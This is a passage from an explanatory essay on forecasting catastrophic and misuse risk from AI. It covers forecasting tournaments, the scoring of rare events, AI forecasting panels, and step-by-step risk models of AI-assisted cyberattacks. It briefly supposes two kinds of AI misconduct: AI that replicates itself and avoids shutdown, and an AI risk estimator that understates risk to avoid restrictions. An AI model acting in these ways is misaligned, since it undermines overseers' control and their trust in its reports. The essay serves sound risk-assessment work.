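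The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the other side's arguments weren't the reason for their change. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the gap, was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

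The groups differed mostly in what they compared AI with. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is an example of the reference class problem. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because both groups were informed, yet they could not name any evidence that would settle the matter before 2030.

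The sceptics and the concerned group were closer on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

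Neither group was a random sample. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose the concerned participants on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the effective altruism movement. The 20% is the view of people chosen because they were worried, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of AI experts in general.

### Track records on AI

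Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, can be useful, because the outcomes are known soon enough to show who forecasts well. Many such forecasts can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

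In 2025 Todd predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

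Other forecasters came closer or erred the other way. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent in one survey predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a well-known scenario of very fast progress that they had helped to write. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

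Superforecasters may also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe, since the expert panel gave a probability for 2050 that was five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. But a capable AI model does harm only through its effects on the world, and the cautious forecasters have done better at predicting those effects. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

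The 2022 tournament provides a more direct test. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On those four, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

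The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risks such as extinction and found no significant correlation. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that if governments use any of these estimates, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice rested on earlier research, mostly about other subjects, and the tournament's results on AI don't support it.

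*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the forecasts fell back close to 0.3% if governments and developers also adopted safeguards.

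In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected no AI model to pass the virology test until after 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, while *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives an average of 22.1% for expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access.

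A regulator could still use the study, because the experts had stated what they would believe if the test result occurred. But they had misjudged the AI models of their own time, which weakens confidence in their estimate of how much such models help an attacker. They may also have assumed that a model with this result would have much more general ability than o3 turned out to have, in which case the 1.5% is too high for o3.

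### How many quiet years it takes

Good calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. For rare events, this takes a very long time to check. Suppose that Ann gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance, Bob gives each one 0.1%, and you have no idea which of them is right. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, Bob looks slightly better, because he gave that outcome 99.9% and Ann gave it 99%. The odds in his favour grow by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach odds of 20 to 1, you need *n* non-events, where

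(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 330

A single disaster would shift the odds tenfold towards Ann, cancelling the effect of about 250 of the non-events. Rarer events require many more non-events. If Ann gives 0.1% and Bob 0.01%, you need about 3,300.

The same calculation applies to the biological forecasts. Distinguishing an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5% would take about 250 years without an epidemic, under constant conditions. Existential catastrophe allows only one trial. If none has occurred by 2100, the odds favouring the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% will have risen by a factor of only 1.25.

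The events must also be independent. A hundred questions about AI accidents next year may all depend on how quickly two or three companies improve their models, and would then be equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's exaggeration of very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable", and they illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he exaggerates every risk smaller than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better than G. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take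 about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is too strong. In their example, F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both forecast the same events, telling them apart with the logarithmic score takes roughly 100,000 forecasts, or somewhat more than 1,000 if the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. A large tournament about rare but ordinary accidents could therefore identify a forecaster like G. But Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably doubt that F's skill with ordinary accidents would carry over to AI extinction.

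Statisticians know that forecasts can pass the standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites a demonstration of this. One remedy is to measure errors on extremes separately and penalise them during training, but this works only if the data contain some extremes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages people to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to aim high. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the values she considers possible. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, her average is 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. Reporting the average does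 not distort a forecast meant for a decision, because the average is also her fair price for a bet. But a forecast of 2.8% can come from someone who thinks the risk is probably 1% or less.

For distant questions, the tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers, because the outcomes might not be known until 2100. This method has worked in other settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But the medians have now been published, so a participant in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them.

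### Forecasts by AI models

The 0.47% estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that uses AI models in place of a human panel. Each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The models repeat this every week for many harms and time periods, which would exhaust a human panel. At AIRO's launch in September 2026, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which the institute selected by their scores on an index of general capability.

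The median of the four models' forecasts is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all four learned from much the same text, and all four can find the published expert forecasts when they search the web. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two must have given at least about 4.5% each. A different selection rule could easily have produced a noticeably lower headline figure.

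The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting on current events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. Answering 50% to everything scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to each event on a list that all happened and 31.1% to each event on another list where none did.

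Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity between AI and superforecasters, arguing that the human scores date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperform individual AI bots in Metaculus's tournaments.

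AI systems may also be copying some of their ForecastBench forecasts from prediction markets, since some of the questions come from these markets and the systems see the market price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that beat the market price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. A model that is good at using market prices has little to use when forecasting AI extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction.

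Even undisputed parity would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, because these tests hardly measure the accuracy of very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% has a squared error about 0.0001 lower than one who gave it 1%. Raising a forecast from 60% to 70% for an event that does happen lowers the squared error by 0.07, which is 700 times as much. An AI system could misjudge the probability of every rare disaster in the test by a factor of ten and still keep the same rank.

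AIRO's forecasts are still useful for some purposes. The same models answer the same questions repeatedly, so a sudden rise in a forecast probability can alert officials to news they should look into, even if the probability itself is wrong. The dashboard also forecasts smaller harms, such as cyber incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which are also rare but have more precedents than extinction.

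### The duty to give reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes an explanation to the companies and researchers harmed by the ban. If it acted on a forecaster's probability, only the forecaster can supply that explanation. In their view, the written rationales from the tournament are inadequate because they contain the sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

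Forecasters, including some at Metaculus, answer that a decision still depends on a probability even if nobody states one. In the earlier example of a $100 million delay that would prevent a possible $1 billion loss, an official who rejects the delay because the forecasts are unreliable has acted as though the probability were below 10%, and nobody can challenge that assumption if it stays unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. That is also a claim about probabilities, so it is fair to ask how large the increase would be and what evidence supports it.

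The reply is right that every decision has a threshold, but the official needs to know only which side of 10% the probability is on. A median of 0.38% from people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred adds little to her saying that she thinks the risk is low and explaining why. Stating the threshold, and the reasons for thinking the risk is above or below it, would answer most of the forecasters' objection and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

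They also hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. This is defensible as a rule about who must justify the use of state power, but it is a poor way to find out how large the risk is. Someone who may be harmed by a released AI model hasn't consented to the risk either, and could ask the government to justify allowing it.

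Instead of restrictions, the two authors recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay asked why the same policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. This is a good question, because uncertainty undermines confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of danger. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, since it is cheap and useful anyway, but it might be far too little if the risk is high.

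*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Narayanan and Kapoor. Abaluck proposes that AI forecasters with access to the laboratories' code, training runs and research notes estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next one to twelve months, and that high estimates trigger regulation. These forecasts would rest on better evidence than a guess about 2100, and they could be scored more often because they cover shorter periods. But much of the evidence would be confidential, so a government that acted on it would struggle to give citizens the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor say they are owed.

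## Estimates built step by step from harm scenarios

The experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times higher if AI models reached certain abilities. A single probability for the end result doesn't show whether they expected more people to try or a larger share of attempts to succeed. Engineers usually estimate each step in a chain of events separately, using records where they exist, as the Reactor Safety Study did. Several research groups have recently adapted this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), to AI.

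### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital loses its patient records if its main computer system fails and the backup then fails too. The main system fails if either the power supply (10% a year) or the software (20% a year) fails. Engineers call this an OR gate. If the two causes are independent, the yearly probability that the main system fails is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. Losing the records requires both the main system and the backup to fail, which is an AND gate, so we multiply the probabilities. If the backup fails in 5% of the cases where the hospital needs it, the yearly probability of losing the records is 0.28 × 0.05, or 1.4%.

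An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. Say an intruder gets into the hospital's network. Staff have a 90% chance of noticing in time, and if they don't, the backup has an 80% chance of saving the records. The tree has three branches: no loss (90%), a day of disruption (8%) and lost records (2%). If the disruption costs $1 million and the lost records cost $10 million, the expected damage per intrusion is $280,000. Each branch is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and damage.

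Multiplying along a branch is correct only if each probability is estimated given that the earlier steps happened. The 80% has to be the backup's success rate after an unnoticed intrusion, which may well be lower than its success rate after a power cut.

### The SaferAI method

Murray and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, use trees of this kind in a six-step method that begins with choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they start with 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack types, and keep a small number that are plausible, common in the historical record and likely to change if attackers use AI.

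In the next step, they split the yearly damage from each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They then split the probability of success into a probability for each step an attacker has to complete. How finely to split it is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a benchmark. But a model with one fixed route leaves out the other routes an attacker might take. Two experts may also imagine different ways of completing the same step, so an estimate that combines their answers may describe an attack that neither had in mind.

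The third step is to estimate a baseline for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. Murray and colleagues base it on crime statistics, surveys, incident reports and case studies, and ask a specialist to review it. To test this review, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch large errors, although the test involved only one reviewer and one set of estimates.

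Next, the team chooses benchmarks as evidence of what AI models can do, because they cost little to rerun on every new model. A trial in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be more informative than a benchmark score, but such trials are expensive and each covers only the model it used. The team ranks the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and picks about five, from easy to hard.

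The fifth step links those tasks to the risk. For each factor, the team asks experts what its value would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. The answers form a lookup table. When a developer releases a new AI model, an analyst can find the model's level on the benchmark and read the number of attackers, the success rate and the other factors from the table.

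For each answer, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. In the last step, the analysts turn these into a range for the total. They fit a Beta distribution to each probability because it covers values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction, which suits an expert who thinks 2% is most likely but 6% is possible. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related distribution called PERT, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

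A computer then draws one value for each factor at random from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results is the estimate. Within each run, all the values come from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, that pessimism carries through to the result.

### A worked example

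The figures in this example are invented. Forty criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. With AI, a few more groups join in, and the groups work a little faster and succeed more often.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 44 | 1.1 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
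| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $40 million | $79.2 million | 1.98 |

The marginal risk is $39.2 million a year. No factor rises by more than half, but together they almost double the damage. Because the factors multiply, an analyst can divide the increase among them in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of each factor's new value to its old one. The success rate accounts for 59% of the increase, the extra attempts for 27% and the extra groups for 14%, so a defender with a small budget might start with measures that make attacks fail.

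However, the 3% is a guess. If the experts' uncertainty about it follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 97, the average is still 3%, but the most likely value is about 2%, and there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.8% and 6.2%. With the other factors fixed, expected yearly damage still averages $79.2 million, with a 90% range of $22 million to $164 million.

The bottom of that range is below the $40 million baseline. Read literally, the distribution gives a 19% chance that attackers do less damage with AI than without it. This is misleading, because anything that made the success rate with AI lower than the experts think, such as better defences than they assumed, would probably lower the rate without AI too. The simulation has to vary the two rates together to give a sensible range for the uplift.

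The example also shows why the analysts need distributions. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which here is a success rate of about 2%. Multiplying the best guesses would give about $54 million, roughly a third less than the average of $79.2 million, because this leaves out the small chance of a much higher success rate.

The range becomes much wider when all four factors are uncertain. If the experts knew each one only to within a factor of three in either direction, and their errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the total would be uncertain by a factor of nine in either direction, so the top of the range would be 81 times the bottom.

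### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by national governments. They used two 40-task benchmarks: Cybench, made up of hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team relied on an AI model playing five different experts.

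The baseline for the ransomware scenario has the same form as the invented example. Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, which gives roughly $102 million a year. These inputs come partly from published figures, which disagree. Security companies put the mean ransom payment between about $0.55 million and $3.9 million, for different years and company sizes. The team chose $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, although in one survey at least 56% had paid.

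The explicit structure lets a critic see how much such a choice matters. If 56% of victims paid, the average ransom cost per attack would rise from $165,000 to $308,000. But the cost of recovering from an attack, which the team put at $650,000, makes up most of the damage, so the total would rise by only 18%. An error in the number of groups would matter far more, because doubling that number doubles the total. The number is also hard to check, since criminal groups don't disclose their membership.

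The team found uplift in seven of the nine scenarios for attackers using the best AI models of October 2025. The largest was in the invoice fraud by amateurs, where the AI estimators predicted that AI would help attackers write personalised emails and research victims. The estimated damage was even higher for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios, AI mostly attracted more attackers, and in others it mostly raised their success rate or the damage they did. These figures assume that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI model and that defenders don't improve their methods in response.

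In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers used AI. The AI estimators reasoned that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. Part of the fall therefore comes from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty, so the lower estimates are not evidence that AI had made large companies safer.

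When attackers use the AI models of 2025 for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the AI estimators' 90% range for expected yearly damage runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold difference. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this range about whether the damage exceeds $100 million a year. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions and suggest that comparisons between scenarios are more useful. This is reasonable when an error affects every scenario equally and so cancels out of the comparison, but the two scenarios with falling damage show that errors don't always cancel.

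### Eliciting estimates from experts

Analysts rely on expert judgement to link a benchmark score to real-world damage, so the quality of the estimate depends largely on how they question the experts. Good practice begins with a precise question. If analysts ask "Will AI help ransomware gangs?", each expert will imagine a different gang. The SaferAI team specified the type of attacker, the type of victim, the hardest task the AI model could solve and the success rate without AI.

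The team followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer alone, so that a confident or senior colleague can't sway them. They then discuss their answers and reasons, which often reveals that two people understood the question differently. Finally, each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the analysts combine these second estimates. In the cyber study, superforecasters led the discussion and pressed the experts for their reasons.

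The workload for experts is heavy. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate needed a range and a written reason, and the experts had to go through them twice. To save time, the team skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Fatigue or inattention may explain some odd answers. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

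An expert's stated range is also hard to trust as a measure of their uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

One remedy is to ask the experts calibration questions, such as how many attacks were reported in some country last year. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts can look them up and check how often the true value falls inside each expert's range. Some protocols then weight the experts by their performance, an approach that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for safety studies. Suppose one expert puts a probability at 1% and another at 10%. Equal weights give 5.5%. If the first expert did much better on the calibration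 questions and gets 80% of the weight, the result is 2.8%.

The SaferAI team gave its experts calibration exercises as practice but weighted the experts equally. This is defensible with nine people, because weighting by performance could give one person most of the weight after a few lucky answers. Performance weighting also works only if skill at the calibration questions carries over to the risk estimates. Someone who knows last year's crime statistics well may have no special insight into what criminals would do with an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

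### AI models as simulated experts

Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, far more than volunteers can supply. The team therefore gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds and had it answer as each of them. Its estimates for the ransomware scenario can be compared with those of the human experts.

The AI estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also became less certain as they considered more capable AI models, which makes sense because nobody has seen such models in use. The AI estimators'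 uncertainty showed no clear pattern, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model.

The results for eight scenarios may be too low because AI estimators produced all of them. The estimators' instructions may be one reason. The description of the defensive security specialist listed "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" as a bias, and another persona was "risk-averse, [with] strong emphasis on control effectiveness". The team included these traits to get a variety of opinions, but they may also have lowered the estimates.

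The team had run other checks before relying on the AI estimators. The estimates rose when attackers were more skilled, fell when defences were stronger, and followed the same trend as estimates from one of two groups of human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue that AI models may have learned enough from research papers and threat reports to stand in for an expert panel, at a cost low enough for routine use. Their AI panels' estimates correlated strongly with known benchmark results (0.87 to 0.95). This is good evidence that AI models can judge how well other AI models will do on a test, but much weaker evidence that they can judge the damage criminals would do with such a model.

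Using AI models to estimate the risk from AI models is also somewhat circular. An estimator that underrates what AI can do will also underrate how much it helps attackers, and therefore the risk. An AI model with the goal of avoiding restrictions would have a reason to give low estimates, although nothing in the cyber study suggests that this happened. The study also relied on AI for other inputs. An earlier Claude model drafted expert profiles for the method, and AI models ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, with a human expert checking part of the ranking. An error that these models share could affect several inputs at once.

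Agreement among the five personas is also weak evidence, because they are one AI model with five sets of instructions. Murray and colleagues note that the personas disagreed less than the human experts did and may have been too similar to one another. Comparing the personas with people can show whether they reproduce human judgement, which would make the method cheaper, but not whether that judgement was right.

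### Splitting the question or asking it whole

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI team's plain account of its method, a reader questioned whether splitting the problem helps. He suggested describing the AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts can then allow for things that the four factors leave out. For example, many more criminals may take up attacks if they become very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses become painful.

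Such reactions could easily outweigh all the effects included in the worked example. If higher profits drew in 80 groups instead of 44, expected damage would be $144 million a year rather than $79.2 million. If better defences instead halved the success rate to 1.5%, expected damage would be $39.6 million a year, slightly less than without AI.

The team replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited three older studies in which splitting a question improved the answers. It also argued that experts who disagree about a total may just be imagining different scenarios. The reader thought this made matters worse, because if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

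The reader is right about accuracy, at least until someone tests the two approaches against each other on cyber risk. Experts' agreement on the steps supports the total only if they also accept the structure. But a total alone doesn't help a company decide which defence to pay for, or give a critic anything specific to dispute. The team would like to use both approaches and treat a gap between their results as a sign that the model has left something out. That seems the best answer, but the team has so far lacked the time and money to do it.

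### Bands for likelihood and severity

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can give meaningful point estimates for unprecedented events. They also point out that nobody can break a modern AI model into components with known failure rates, the way engineers break a power grid into generators and cables to calculate its reliability. Their framework, PRA for AI, keeps the chains of events from traditional probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but uses broad bands instead of point estimates.

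An assessor works through a list of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet). For each item, she looks for ways it could lead to harm, tracing causes forwards from the system to society and backwards from possible harms to the system. She then places the likelihood and severity of each scenario in a band and records her evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

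The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of capability, misuse and harm. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the assessor puts the probability of capability between 10% and 100%, and those of misuse and harm between 1% and 10% each. The product could be anything from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range, because each of the three bands covers a factor of ten. To put the scenario in a single band, she has to make a further judgement that the extremes are unlikely.

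Bands are also poorly suited to measuring uplift. In the worked example, AI raised expected damage from $40 million to $79.2 million, but both figures fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so the rating wouldn't change. This matters less for Wisakanto and colleagues, who aim to estimate absolute risk.

The main advantage of PRA for AI is coverage. It directs the assessor to look for hazards that nobody has listed yet, whereas SaferAI's method discards most combinations at the start. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming", which is a fair warning about the work involved. Still, bands may be the most that anyone can offer for risks with no historical baseline, such as loss of control over AI. SaferAI is using a more qualitative approach for that risk.

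### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most AI companies' thresholds for cyber risk are yes-or-no limits on capability, often with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A company using such a threshold can't tell how close it is to the limit, or how much new evidence should worry it. They propose using Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a table showing how its probability depends on the variables that influence it. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its factors, but mainly to calculate a total.

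Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. They break AI's effect down into more realistic messages, better targeting, automation and greater volume, and also consider how defenders use AI to stop the messages. A very small network of this kind might have two causes: whether a new AI model can run a phishing campaign without human help, and whether email filters are weak or strong. The outcome would be whether successful phishing doubles within a year. The figures here are invented.

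| Can the AI model run a campaign alone? | Email filters | Probability that successful phishing doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 40% |
| Yes | Strong | 10% |
| No | Weak | 8% |
| No | Strong | 2% |

Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 30% chance that the AI model has the ability and an independent 50% chance that filters are weak. The probability of doubling is then 25% if the model has the ability (the average of the top two rows) and 5% if it doesn't (the average of the bottom two). The overall probability is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 11%.

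The developer then runs a test that a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 20% of the time. The new model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

and the probability that phishing doubles rises from 11% to 18%. If the regulator had set a risk threshold of 15%, the test result would have taken the AI model over it. The network can also show what would bring it back. If email providers could guarantee strong filters before the release, the probability would fall to about 7%.

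The same table can be used in reverse, to infer an AI model's ability from observed harm. If successful phishing doubled and nobody had run the test, the probability that the model has the ability would rise from 30% to 68%. An incident can therefore change the assessment of a model, just as a test can, which a simple capability threshold doesn't allow for.

Supplying all the probabilities is difficult. Two yes-or-no causes need four rows of probabilities, but ten need 1,024, and there will be no records for most of them. SaferAI avoids this by assuming that an attack fails if any step fails, so each step needs only one probability for each level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this assumption, their network can't answer every question. It gives the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not the probability that one step succeeds if another has failed.

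### Data and judgement

All of these methods use some data, but in different places.

| Method | Inputs that can rest on data | Inputs that rest on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's six steps | Crime statistics and surveys for the baseline; benchmark scores | The choice of scenarios; many baseline values; the link from benchmark scores to every factor |
| PRA for AI | Test results; experience with similar AI systems | The chains of events; most likelihood and severity bands |
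| Bayesian network | Test results and their error rates; incident records | The choice of variables; most of the table for abilities that are new; the threshold |
| Direct forecast | Background material that the experts read | The whole probability |

In every row, the step from what an AI model can do to what people will do with it rests on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. So far, only experts, or AI models imitating them, have estimated how those scores translate into risk. If the experts disagree by a factor of ten about what a benchmark score means for risk, measuring that score precisely does little to narrow the range of the final estimate.

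Controlled trials could replace some of this judgement. Researchers could give an AI model to one group of people but not another, and compare how often each group completes a step in a safe test environment. Murray and colleagues would prefer such evidence, but they point out that it is expensive and that nobody can recruit a national intelligence service for a realistic trial. Trials can also measure only existing AI models, whereas a regulator may need an estimate for one that a developer plans to release next year.

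## Errors from linked steps, missing scenarios and flawed models

An estimate built from steps can be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if the experts answer every question well. The steps may depend on one another, the analyst may have left scenarios out, the argument behind the model may contain a mistake, or the final average may not suit the decision.

### Linked steps

Suppose an attack takes five steps, and each has a 30% chance of success with help from a new AI model. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

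But the 30% may be an average over two possibilities. Say there is a 30% chance that the AI model is highly capable, in which case each step succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise, each step succeeds about 8.6% of the time. Every step still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds is now

0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.086⁵ ≈ 9.8%

which is forty times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the first possibility, in which all five steps become likely at once.

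Links like this are common with AI because the same AI model helps with every step. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Experts' mistakes also create links, since someone who underrates the AI model at one step will probably underrate it at the others. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent.

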